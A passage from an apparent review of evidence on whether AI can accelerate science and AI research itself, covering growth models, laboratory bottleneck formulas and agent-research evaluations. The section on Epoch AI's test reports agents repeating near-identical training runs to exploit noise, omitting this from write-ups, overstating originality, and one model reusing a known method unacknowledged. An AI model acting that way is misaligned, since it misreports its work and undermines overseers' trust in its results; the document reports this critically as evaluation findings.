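Both figures assume ρ = 0 and therefore no hard ceiling from compute. This assumption has only a moderate effect on the initial jump. Allowing for the difficulty of dividing research among many workers, Forethought calculates a 15-fold speed-up from the arrival of AI researchers. The same labour in a CES function with equal weights gives a speed-up of about 7.5 at ρ = −0.2, which is close to the median Forethought adopted anyway, and 3.5 at ρ = −0.5. The difference grows over a longer explosion, and the odds of ten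 years' progress in one year would fall most. Davidson does try to include the risk of a compute limit in his wider estimate of 10 to 40 per cent for about five years' progress in one year.

The most recent calibration suggests that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how much a gain in AI capability, measured on an index compiled by Epoch AI, raises the productivity of AI research. Progress would accelerate without more people or chips if one extra point on the index raised productivity by at least 15 per cent. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the figure has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and is rising. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and engineers' reports are weak evidence for it. In their model,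 the loop could also become self-sustaining and then weaken as compute for experiments runs short.

### Training runs, chips and power

All of these models treat compute only as a quantity, but a training run also takes time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that some of the calculations in training must wait for earlier ones to finish. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but beyond some point only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten any single experiment. This is again the difference between throughput and latency, and on this account AI researchers face a milder version of the biologist's wait for cells to grow.

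Trammell criticizes standard growth models for letting progress go arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at once. A million AI researchers would have to avoid duplicating each other's work and learn from each other's results. If methods for dividing up research improve as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual forecasts of an explosion hold. If they improve more slowly, the explosion arrives later, and if they improve slowly enough, automation speeds up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody knows which case applies. To test this, Trammell suggests giving progressively larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time.

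If a new generation of models takes three months to train, a company that trains them one after another gets at most four generations a year. To get ten, it has to train each in about five weeks, either by using more chips per run or by using some of the efficiency gains from its own research for speed instead of capability. Forethought ran a variant of its simulation that includes this tradeoff, and the odds stayed roughly the same.

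They cannot do the same for the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has depended on growing compute, and that shortages of power or capital may slow the growth in compute. A laboratory that runs out of ways to economise on compute then has to wait for new chip factories, power stations and grid connections. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrated on software for much the same reason. A better algorithm can go into the next training run almost at once, while a better chip design takes a long time to manufacture in quantity.

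## Models of how far experiments limit laboratory science

Forecasts about AI research depend on how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. In biology, chemistry and materials science, forecasts depend on how much of a project's time would remain if the thinking were instant. Published estimates of that remainder differ widely, mostly because researchers assume different amounts of waiting.

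### A formula for a biomedical project

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, divide a research project into nine tasks: reviewing what is known, forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, getting ethics approval, carrying out the experiment, analysing the data, interpreting the results, writing the paper and publishing it. They classify carrying out the experiment as physical work and the other eight tasks as cognitive.

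Hebenstreit and colleagues then searched five years of literature, up to March 2025, for reported speed-ups from AI and laboratory automation, and found 20 figures in 16 publications. Most were either below 3 or above 10 for physical tasks and 50 for cognitive ones. At the low end, a robotic chemistry system made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120. At the high end, an AI system wrote an encyclopaedia-style article in 8 minutes, a job that human editors say takes 10 to 40 hours. They used the low group to estimate that current AI could speed up every task in a project twofold. They used the high group to choose the factors for a much more advanced AI, 100 for cognitive tasks and 25 for physical ones.

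They put these factors into a formula:

total research time = compressible time / acceleration factor + non-compressible time

This is Amdahl's law with irreducible time as a part that never gets any faster.

One worked example uses an invented 36-month project, about the length of a doctorate. It has 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work, 3 of which cannot be shortened. Speeding up the cognitive work 100-fold reduces it to about a week, but the 12 months of physical work remain, so the project takes 12.2 months. If robots also do the other 9 months of physical work 25 times as fast, that work takes 0.36 months, and the total falls to 3.6 months.

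| Project length in months | Physical work as now | Physical work 2 times as fast | Physical work 25 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work as now | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Cognitive work 2 times as fast | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Cognitive work 100 times as fast | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

The bottom right-hand figure, 3.6 months, is a tenfold gain, and 3 of those months are waiting that cannot be shortened. Even better AI or faster robots would save at most another 18 days.

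### What the tenfold gain depends on

Hebenstreit and colleagues chose the three irreducible months for illustration and did not measure them. Changing that one number, and keeping both speed-ups at their maximum, changes the answer more than anything else in the formula:

| Irreducible months, out of 12 physical | Project length in months | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 50-fold |
| 1 | 1.7 | 21-fold |
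| 3 | 3.6 | 10-fold |
| 6 | 6.5 | 5.6-fold |
| 12 | 12.2 | 2.9-fold |

In the last row, all the physical work consists of waiting, so the robots don't shorten the project. A project that screens enzymes in a dish belongs near the top of the table, and one that follows ageing mice belongs near the bottom. Hebenstreit and colleagues also expect much smaller gains in work on whole organisms.

The 25-fold physical factor is also less well supported than it seems, because much of the evidence for it concerns throughput rather than speed. One robot chemist in Hebenstreit and colleagues' sample has a roughly 40-fold figure largely because it handles 16 samples at once. They warn readers to distinguish speed from throughput, but their formula has no way to do so. It divides the length of the project by the physical factor, as if each experiment finished sooner, which is valid only if the experiments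 can run in parallel.

The months counted as cognitive work also include waiting. In the cited studies, ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average, and a paper takes an average of 199 days to get from preprint to journal. Reviewers spend about six hours on a review, yet one study found that peer review took 17 weeks. Dividing this time by 100 assumes that committees and journals speed up as much as the scientists do. If approval still took 50 days and publication 199, the 3.6-month project would take nearly 12 months, and the gain would be threefold. This delay is easier to shorten than the time cells take to grow, though, because institutions can change their procedures and other scientists can use a preprint on the day it appears.

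Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out two bigger changes: replacing experiments with simulations, and choosing experiments so well that a project needs fewer of them. Either would shorten the months they treat as irreducible, so the tenfold gain is not an upper limit on what AI could do for biology.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) also reaches a limit of about tenfold, but from opposite premises. It assumes that routine work, such as running assays and screening compounds, makes up 90 per cent of scientific labour, and that AI can speed up all of it. The slow 10 per cent is insight, which has to come one step after another. Amdahl's law then gives the tenfold limit, which the paper treats as support for Amodei's compressed century. In the Vienna formula, AI removes almost all of the thinking time, and the time for the experiment remains. The two results match by coincidence, because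 of the shares each assumes, so the match should not increase confidence in the tenfold figure.

### Eight biologists' view of the factors

Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight biomedical researchers whether the maximum speed-up assumed for each of the nine tasks was plausible in a future with highly autonomous AI and robotics. Each researcher had led or coordinated a study that appeared in a prominent journal between 2020 and 2025, and estimated how long that study had taken. By their estimates, the studies took 72 months on average, twice as long as the invented project, and cognitive tasks took up 73 per cent of that time.

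Most respondents thought the speed-up factors were too high for the core scientific work. All seven who answered the question about experimental design called 100-fold an overestimate, as did seven of the eight who answered about forming hypotheses. Seven of eight also called the 25-fold factor for carrying out experiments an overestimate. Respondents were more willing to accept large speed-ups for paperwork. Four of seven found a 100-fold speed-up plausible for ethics approval, four of eight for writing the paper, and three of eight for publication.

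Some of their comments were about irreducible time. One researcher noted that taking blood from 200 people takes a definite amount of time, and another had to measure an effect three months after an intervention. That wait alone would use up all the irreducible time allowed in the worked example. All eight also expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial.

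A panel of eight cannot represent biomedicine, and half of its members were drawn from papers in two journals of immunology and allergy. The answers also don't show how large the researchers thought the overestimate was, since someone who believed in a 90-fold speed-up and someone who believed in none could both tick "overestimate". Laboratory experience helps more in judging how long work with cells takes than in judging how well a future AI will design experiments. The researchers saw a table of published speed-ups before they answered, which would probably have raised their estimates, so the questionnaire does not explain their scepticism.

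If they are right, the gain in the example is still substantial. If thinking speeds up tenfold instead of 100-fold, the project takes 5.8 months. If physical work also speeds up only twofold, the project takes 9.9 months, between a quarter and a third of the original time.

### Weak links in the economy and in research

The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) make a more general version of the same argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They treat the economy as a long list of tasks that combine through a CES function, the formula that the models of AI research use for labour and compute. They set the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 0.3, which corresponds to a ρ of about −2.3 and is far more pessimistic than any value proposed for AI research. At such a low elasticity every task is a "weak link", because a shortage of any one limits total output however plentiful the others are.

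Suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at a group of tasks that account for a share *s* of all costs, and nothing else changes. Output then grows by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply this to cognitive work, which they approximate as half of all paid work, or about a third of the American economy. Infinite productivity in that third would raise output by less than a fifth. Even with infinite productivity in 95 per cent of tasks, output would rise only 3.6-fold. The result is very sensitive to σ. At σ = 0.75, infinite productivity in the cognitive third would more than triple output.

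Weak links also limit research in this model, because new ideas come from spending part of the economy's ordinary output on research. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, if machines keep improving at the rate they have across American private business since 1950, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040 and explodes shortly before 2060, provided that no task remains that only people can do.

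Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously each takes these bottlenecks. But part of the disagreement is about when automation will arrive. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because its author expects automation to come earlier than Charles Jones allows for. A weak link in the model is a task that people still do, and it is weak because people improve slowly. Someone who expects capable robots in five years can therefore accept the whole framework and still forecast explosive growth.

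Robots might take over a laboratory's pipetting and animal care long before machines do in the model. But a culture that takes two weeks to grow would still take two weeks after full automation, because the wait is not a task that a machine can take over from a person.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, a different economist from Charles Jones, applies the idea directly to research. In his model, a research field is a set of tasks, and the parameter θ corresponds to ρ. An earlier study he co-wrote estimated θ for hundreds of fields and found a median of about −1, the value that gives Amdahl's law. Those estimates come from how researchers combine in teams, so applying them to machines is an extrapolation.

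Roughly a third of research spending in rich countries goes to non-labour inputs such as equipment, materials and buildings. With θ at −1, infinite productivity in the tasks this spending covers would make research 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of those tasks, because the rest depend on equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, research would be 1.44 times as fast. The gains become large only when AI takes over human tasks too. An infinitely capable AI that did all the non-labour tasks and a quarter of the human ones would make research 4 times as fast, and one that did 90 per cent of the human ones would make it 225 times as fast. Benjamin Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was an enormous advance on one task, but in his view it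 has not by itself done much to speed up drug design as a whole.

Amdahl's law alone would give a speedup of 1.5 for the first of these cases, where Benjamin Jones gets 2.25. His figure is higher because, in his model, a laboratory that no longer has to pay for the automated tasks spends the savings on the remaining ones, which speeds up the whole by another factor of 1.5. The extra spending helps if the remaining tasks are short of staff or equipment, but not if they consist of waiting for cells to grow. Without this shift in spending, the figure of 225 falls to 15. The model's most optimistic numbers for the laboratory sciences therefore depend on money being able to relieve whatever bottleneck is left.

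### Better designs and fewer tests

Tasks in these models get faster or cheaper, but their number stays the same. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, allow for better thinking that makes some of the tests unnecessary. They describe scientific productivity, ω, as the product of four stages:

ω = α · β · γ · δ

Here α is productivity in finding questions, β is productivity in finding ideas, γ is the chance that a given design passes its test, and δ is the number of tests a scientist can perform in a given time. The running example is a search for a small molecule that binds to a faulty protein. The expected number of tests is 1/γ, so if one candidate in a hundred binds, the team should expect to run about 100 tests. An AI that raises the success rate to one in ten reduces the expected number to 10, and productivity rises tenfold even though each test takes as long as before.

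The strongest formal reason to think that intelligence can get past a laboratory bottleneck is that better design can raise the share of candidates that succeed, but that share cannot exceed 100 per cent. If one candidate in 20 succeeds today, perfect design would yield 20 times as many successes from the same number of tests, and after that only faster testing would help.

The gain may also not make research faster, because productivity in this model means results per scientist. A team that used to test 100 molecules side by side in a two-week assay, and now tests only the one that works, saves a lot of labour and material but still waits two weeks. Time falls in proportion to the number of tests only where the team would otherwise have run them one after another. The model also treats a single test as decisive, whereas a drug design is tested first for binding to the protein and then in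 cells, animals and people, and it can fail at each step.

Agrawal and colleagues expect testing to become the bottleneck in materials science, where researchers must synthesise and measure each compound, and in medicine, where treatments must go through clinical trials. They cite a finding that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold was released, to check and interpret its predictions. They contrast these fields with machine learning, where researchers can test a design by running code and may run thousands of experiments a day. That pace is realistic for small experiments, but much less so for the near-frontier training runs that may determine whether an idea matters.

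### Einstein, the eclipse and existing data

Some forecasters think that a far better reasoner would need so few experiments that such ceilings would hardly matter. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* makes this case in the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. They accept that very fast minds would still have to wait for results, but argue that thinking can replace much of the waiting. A good enough reasoner may notice that old observations already contain the answer, find a quicker test that is just as reliable, run many rough tests in parallel, or combine several experiments into one whose results only a very capable mind could disentangle. It may even skip the test by building something that works whichever theory is true.

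Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In 1919 astronomers photographed stars near the sun during a total eclipse and found that the sun's gravity bent their light as Einstein had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares put the wait for this test at eight years and argue that it held up no real progress, because careful thinkers could tell that the theory was right before the eclipse. It already explained a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not.

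The point about Mercury is sound. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the planet's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, and Einstein's equations gave the missing amount without any adjustable number. The eight-year figure is more questionable, because it counts from 1911, when Einstein published an earlier calculation that gave only half the correct bending of light. He finished the theory in 1915, less than four years before the eclipse. He found the mistake by developing the theory further, without eclipse observations, which supports the argument that thought can replace experiments. But anyone who had trusted the 1911 calculation without testing it would have been confident in a wrong number.

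The example also depends on unusually good conditions. Einstein needed little new data because generations of observers had already recorded the planet's position, so the anomaly was known precisely even though it was small. Very few theories could account for it, and the right one gave an exact figure to compare with the record.

Biology sometimes offers something similar, mostly in questions about structure. James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the double helix of DNA in 1953 largely from other people's measurements. AlphaFold is the best recent case, since it predicts a protein's shape from its sequence without a new experiment. It got far more out of past experiments than anyone had before, but it needed their data to learn from. The engineer Karthik Duraisamy points out in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* that this data took "probably 100,000 PhD years" of work to produce, and that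 the result solved one problem, going from a sequence to a static shape.

No compact theory predicts whether blocking a certain protein will slow a tumour without damaging the liver, and many mechanisms could produce the same early results. Hebenstreit and colleagues report that predicting how a cell behaves remains difficult without comprehensive data on what happens when researchers disturb its parts. The published record also contains less information than its size suggests, because scientists seldom publish failed experiments. *Scaling Science* (2026) describes how this selective reporting limits what AI models can learn about when an experiment works. An AI that read the literature better than any person would find connections that people have missed, but it could not recover results that nobody wrote down.

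Agrawal and colleagues describe an "Einstein test" for AI proposed by Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. Developers would train a model only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it arrived at general relativity. A pass would show that machines can make this kind of leap, but it would reveal much less about how often biologists already have the data needed for one.

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project as an example of capable people finding and removing bottlenecks. The project set out to read human DNA in fifteen years for $3 billion, and it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. They say researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. But reading DNA involves no long wait for an organism, so better machines could shorten almost every part of the job. The project is therefore a good precedent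 for removing equipment bottlenecks but a poor one for speeding up trials that have to follow patients for years.

### Queues, handling and irreducible time

Arguments about laboratory limits often go wrong because they mix delays that have different remedies. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives a typical list for biomedicine: a grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, recruiting participants for a clinical study takes years, cell lines have to grow, and samples have to be shipped. These delays are all real, but a funder could soon shorten the grant process, and that would not make cells grow faster.

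Apart from such institutional delays, laboratory work can be slow because there are too few laboratories, because people handle the materials slowly, or because the process under study takes time. In a hypothetical project, a team needs five rounds of an experiment, each designed from the last result. In every round, it waits three weeks for a free slot in a shared facility, spends a week preparing and measuring samples, and waits two weeks for cells to respond.

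| Change | Time for five rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 30 weeks |
| Enough facilities that nobody has to queue | 15 weeks |
| Robots also do each week of handling in a day | just under 11 weeks |
| A one-day test also replaces the cells in the first four rounds | just over 3 weeks |

Spending more money can end the wait for laboratory capacity. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes one way to spend it, in which laboratories offer physical experiments as services that an AI system can order through software. Delays in recruiting patients are partly a problem of this kind, and hospitals could use AI to search their records for people who qualify for a trial. But building facilities and training staff take time, so adding laboratory capacity is slower than renting more computing power from a cloud provider.

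Robots shorten handling time, work at night and make fewer mistakes, though Hebenstreit and colleagues list high set-up costs, difficulty fixing faults remotely, and a lack of flexibility when a project changes direction. In the invented project, robots save four weeks but can't save more, because ten of the remaining eleven weeks are spent waiting for the cells. This arithmetic doesn't show how much time robot laboratories have saved in practice.

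Only a different experiment avoids those ten weeks. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that developers should put more of their effort into faster tests. In most uses of machine learning, making a prediction takes more resources than checking it, but in science checking takes more. A fast stand-in that agrees more closely with the slow, trusted test is therefore worth more than another system for proposing ideas. Materials scientists already use such stand-ins throughout their field. Machine-learned models of the forces between atoms come close to the accuracy of quantum calculations with far less computation, though those calculations are also a stand-in for making the material and measuring it.

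Simulations used in place of experiments can also mislead. Agrawal and colleagues describe a project in which scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used the results of 40 million quantum simulations to screen porous materials that might capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics said the selected materials would not bind the gas well enough. One of the scientists replied that the team had wanted to try out methods and had never claimed to have conclusively identified new materials.

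The more time a quick test saves, the less reliable it has to be. In the invented project, four quick rounds and a final cell test take 23 days, while five rounds with cells take 75. If the slow route always succeeds, and the team starts again whenever the final test fails, the quick route is faster on average as long as it succeeds more than about three times in ten. A mediocre substitute can therefore be well worth using, provided that a real test follows and a failure only loses time. *Scaling Science* proposes choosing the candidates and the tests together, and using independent physical measurements to correct the quick tests as the work goes on.

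Validating a faster measure is harder in medicine, where the trusted result may be survival after five years. To learn whether a blood marker at three months predicts survival, researchers have to compare the two in the same patients. If earlier trials stored the right samples, an AI could do that at once. Otherwise researchers have to wait five years to validate the marker, and only later trials can use it in place of five-year survival.

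## Controlled tests and interviews on AI-run machine-learning research

Forecasts that AI will speed up AI research before other sciences assume that AI can do AI research. Since early 2025, several groups have tested this by timing developers with and without AI or by giving research problems to agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Faulty engineering, poor judgement about which experiments to run and what they mean, or too little compute could hold an agent back. The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Most later tests support this view, though agents' judgement about experiments has improved quickly in 2026.

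### How much faster developers work with AI

METR runs randomised experiments to measure uplift, which is how much faster a person or team completes given tasks with AI. In its first study, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly selected the tasks for which they could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

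METR began a larger study that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that ten developers from the first study now took 18 per cent less time with AI and the 47 new ones took 4 per cent less, though both confidence intervals include zero. In their August forecast update, Lifland and colleagues express these results as an uplift factor of 1.04 to 1.2.

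METR thinks this range is probably too low, because many of the developers who expect most from AI no longer want to work without it. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it, each of which would have counted as a tenfold speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier, and it could not reliably time people who worked on something else while an agent was running. The missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, however.

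*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this in the same data. The speed-up was 6 per cent overall but 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers can apparently tell to some extent where AI will help, so leaving out those tasks lowers the average. Even so, 12 per cent is far below the twofold coding uplift that Kokotajlo estimates for AI companies in the August update, based partly on a survey of company staff.

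In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script, which is code that trains an existing model further, run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8. The pilot had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how much faster either model makes people than working unaided. Multiplying 1.8 by the earlier range would not give that figure either, because the tasks and participants were different.

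Even a precise measurement of how much AI speeds up coding would give forecasters only part of what they need, because the rest of a project's work limits the overall speedup (Amdahl's law). If coding takes 40 per cent of a project's time and AI doubles its speed, the project goes only 1.25 times as fast. The larger gains in the forecasts require AI to take over the research itself.

### An attempt to invent a training method

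Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can come up with a machine learning technique as good as one that people recently published. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem and learns from a single number that shows, for example, whether its answer was right. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as the error message from a failed program, and turns it into a much more detailed training signal without a separate teacher model (*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, 2026).

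*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access to develop a new training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. Neither model had seen the paper on SDPO, a human-developed technique, and Epoch AI scored each model's improvement over the baseline as a share of SDPO's. If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, for example, a technique that scored 51.5 would have achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's gain.

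GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent on a generous reading, but its technique made training much slower. The part of the technique that stayed within the rules achieved only 15 per cent at similar running times, and even this seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both agents' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When progress stalled, the agents repeated nearly identical training runs, so that random variation could make a useless method look good. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up left out its own repeats. Both agents also overstated how original their methods were. A person would have to check every result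 from such an agent, which would use up some of the time the agent saves.

Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it in the write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Neither fully solved the task, and Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks.

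The 15 per cent figure does not mean that Sol is 15 per cent as good as a human researcher, because SDPO is a single published success, chosen after it had worked, and the test had no human teams starting from the same baseline with the same 3,000 GPU-hours. Many such teams might also have found nothing. The failures of agents that already knew the method are harder to excuse in this way, because those agents did not need the luck to think of it.

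Other tests also find little invention. The AI company Prime Intellect gave several models an optimisation problem without internet access. The models differed widely in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but no run produced a fundamentally new method. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports that agents sometimes reach competitive solutions but rarely produce real innovation.

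### Two questions from unpublished papers

Agents in Epoch AI's test had a number to improve. Much research has no such number, and researchers must also decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission.

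The research questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas a language model can adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data that no longer resembles the data it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and separate GPU credits.

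The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. In a survey before the runs, 9 of 11 of the team's collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

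The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, found its experiments bizarre and thought the agent had settled on its results after the fact. Viet Nguyen objected that the other agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Both reviewers also found the papers very hard to read.

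The agents' first ideas were reasonable, and both human reviewers noticed similarities to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and discarded them too soon. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never started over, even though AI reviewers kept recommending rejection for many of the same reasons as the human experts. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and making smaller claims.

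Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-shift question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's software for running agents, in case their own set-up had caused the problems. That agent found a more realistic dataset, but it also ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution.

Two papers are a very small sample, and both reviewers knew that AI had written what they were grading. The core team also includes Kapoor and Narayanan, who are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this and publish the reviews so that others can judge them. This possible bias matters more for the choice of questions than for the verdicts, because the agents' own AI reviewers never accepted the papers either. Narrower questions might have suited the agents better, and it is unclear how much work at AI companies is as open-ended as the questions in these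 two papers.

### Research judgement without the coding

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found much stronger performance when testing only the ability to design experiments and learn from them. One agent proposes experiments and interprets the results, and another, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Human experts worked under the same conditions with the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill should matter little.

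The eight tasks cover areas such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computation on one H100, a type of AI chip, and runs one experiment at a time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task. If the best human attempt needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2.

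Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert, including salary. Among the leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. This is direct evidence that better thinking can partly make up for scarce chips, at least on small problems. Jaffe and Sherburn also put the recent trend into the AI Futures Model, which raised its estimated chance of a taste-only singularity from 51 to 88 per cent, although they call this a naive extrapolation.

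Progress looks slower when measured by the quality of the final result, which has doubled every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Models are getting much quicker at reaching an expert's result, but their ability to surpass it is improving more slowly.

TasteVal's tasks also have a fast, reliable score, which the questions in the shadow evaluations lacked. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few for the drop to be statistically significant, and the experts in the comparison still had the score and might also have done worse without it. But the drop suggests that some of the models' apparent judgement depends on having an exact target to optimise.

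None of the 540 final model solutions checked had a major component that was new to the literature. Most tuned a known recipe, modified a known method or combined several. Nothing in the experts' solutions counted as an invention either. People and models both do well on problems like these by combining existing methods, so TasteVal shows little about who would be better at finding a new method such as SDPO.

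The best experts were more careful about noise than Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. The agents in the shadow evaluations similarly rejected good hypotheses after weak tests, while those in Epoch AI's test exploited noise to make their methods look better.

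### Whether more compute would have helped

The failures came mainly from poor judgement and unreliable execution, and more compute would probably not have prevented them. Both Opus 4.8 agents in the shadow evaluations spent less than half their budget for model calls, and Kirgis and colleagues report that neither fully used its computing resources. The reviewers objected to the choice of data and experiments and to the reasoning, and a larger budget would not have fixed these problems. GPT-5.6 Sol did run out of money for model calls after just over two days, but mostly because it spent too much on testing hypotheses before scaling one up. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that compute is not the bottleneck for agents.

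A lack of ideas explains only some of the failures. GPT-5.6 Sol fell back on existing methods in Epoch AI's test, which looks like a shortage of ideas. But Fable 5.1 had the right idea and abandoned it, and the agents in the shadow evaluations began with ideas that experts liked. They were bad at testing an idea fairly and at working out what to do when it failed.

The designs differ in how well they can separate engineering, judgement and compute:

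| Test | What it isolates | What it leaves mixed or untested |
|---|---|---|
| METR's developer studies | The effect of AI on the time a task takes | Research judgement and access to compute |
| Owen and Bye | Part of the difficulty of execution, by using models that knew the method | Ideas and engineering in the main runs; larger budgets |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Nothing by design, though logs and reviews show where the work failed | The effect of a larger compute budget |
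| Jaffe and Sherburn | Judgement about experiments, with the coding agent and chips held constant | Choosing the problem; research at large scale |

None of these tests varied the same agent's experiment compute to measure how much its results improved. They therefore do not show how far labour can replace compute, the number missing from the models of AI research. An agent that wastes 3,000 GPU-hours does not need more chips yet, but a better agent might use those hours well and soon run short.

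The compute budgets are also tiny next to a frontier company's. TasteVal's 40 GPU-hours are enough for small experiments, and even Epoch AI's 3,000 are far fewer than a frontier training run uses. A planned benchmark from OpenRSI, a research community, would allow roughly 6,000 to 21,000 H100-hours per run. Agents would have more compute to test whether results from small experiments hold at larger scale, though that scale would still be well below the frontier.

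### Five researchers on 900 times the labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 in which five current or former researchers at leading AI companies were asked about a hypothetical scenario where AI can do all of this work. Each employee has 30 equally skilled AI copies that think 30 times as fast, which is the same 900-fold rise in cognitive labour as at the start of Forethought's simulation. The company's compute for experiments and training grows only at its usual rate, and the copies run on additional chips.

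The researchers estimated how much faster one of their own past projects would have gone, and how soon AI would make progress that would normally take several years. Converted into speed-ups, their answers were:

| Researcher | One past project | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times over 3 normal years of progress, 2 to 2.5 over 10, 3 over 30 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times over 5 normal years |
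| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | 20 times over 60 normal years |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times over 3 normal years, 2.5 to 3.3 over 10 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 times over 3 normal years, 5 to 10 over 10 |

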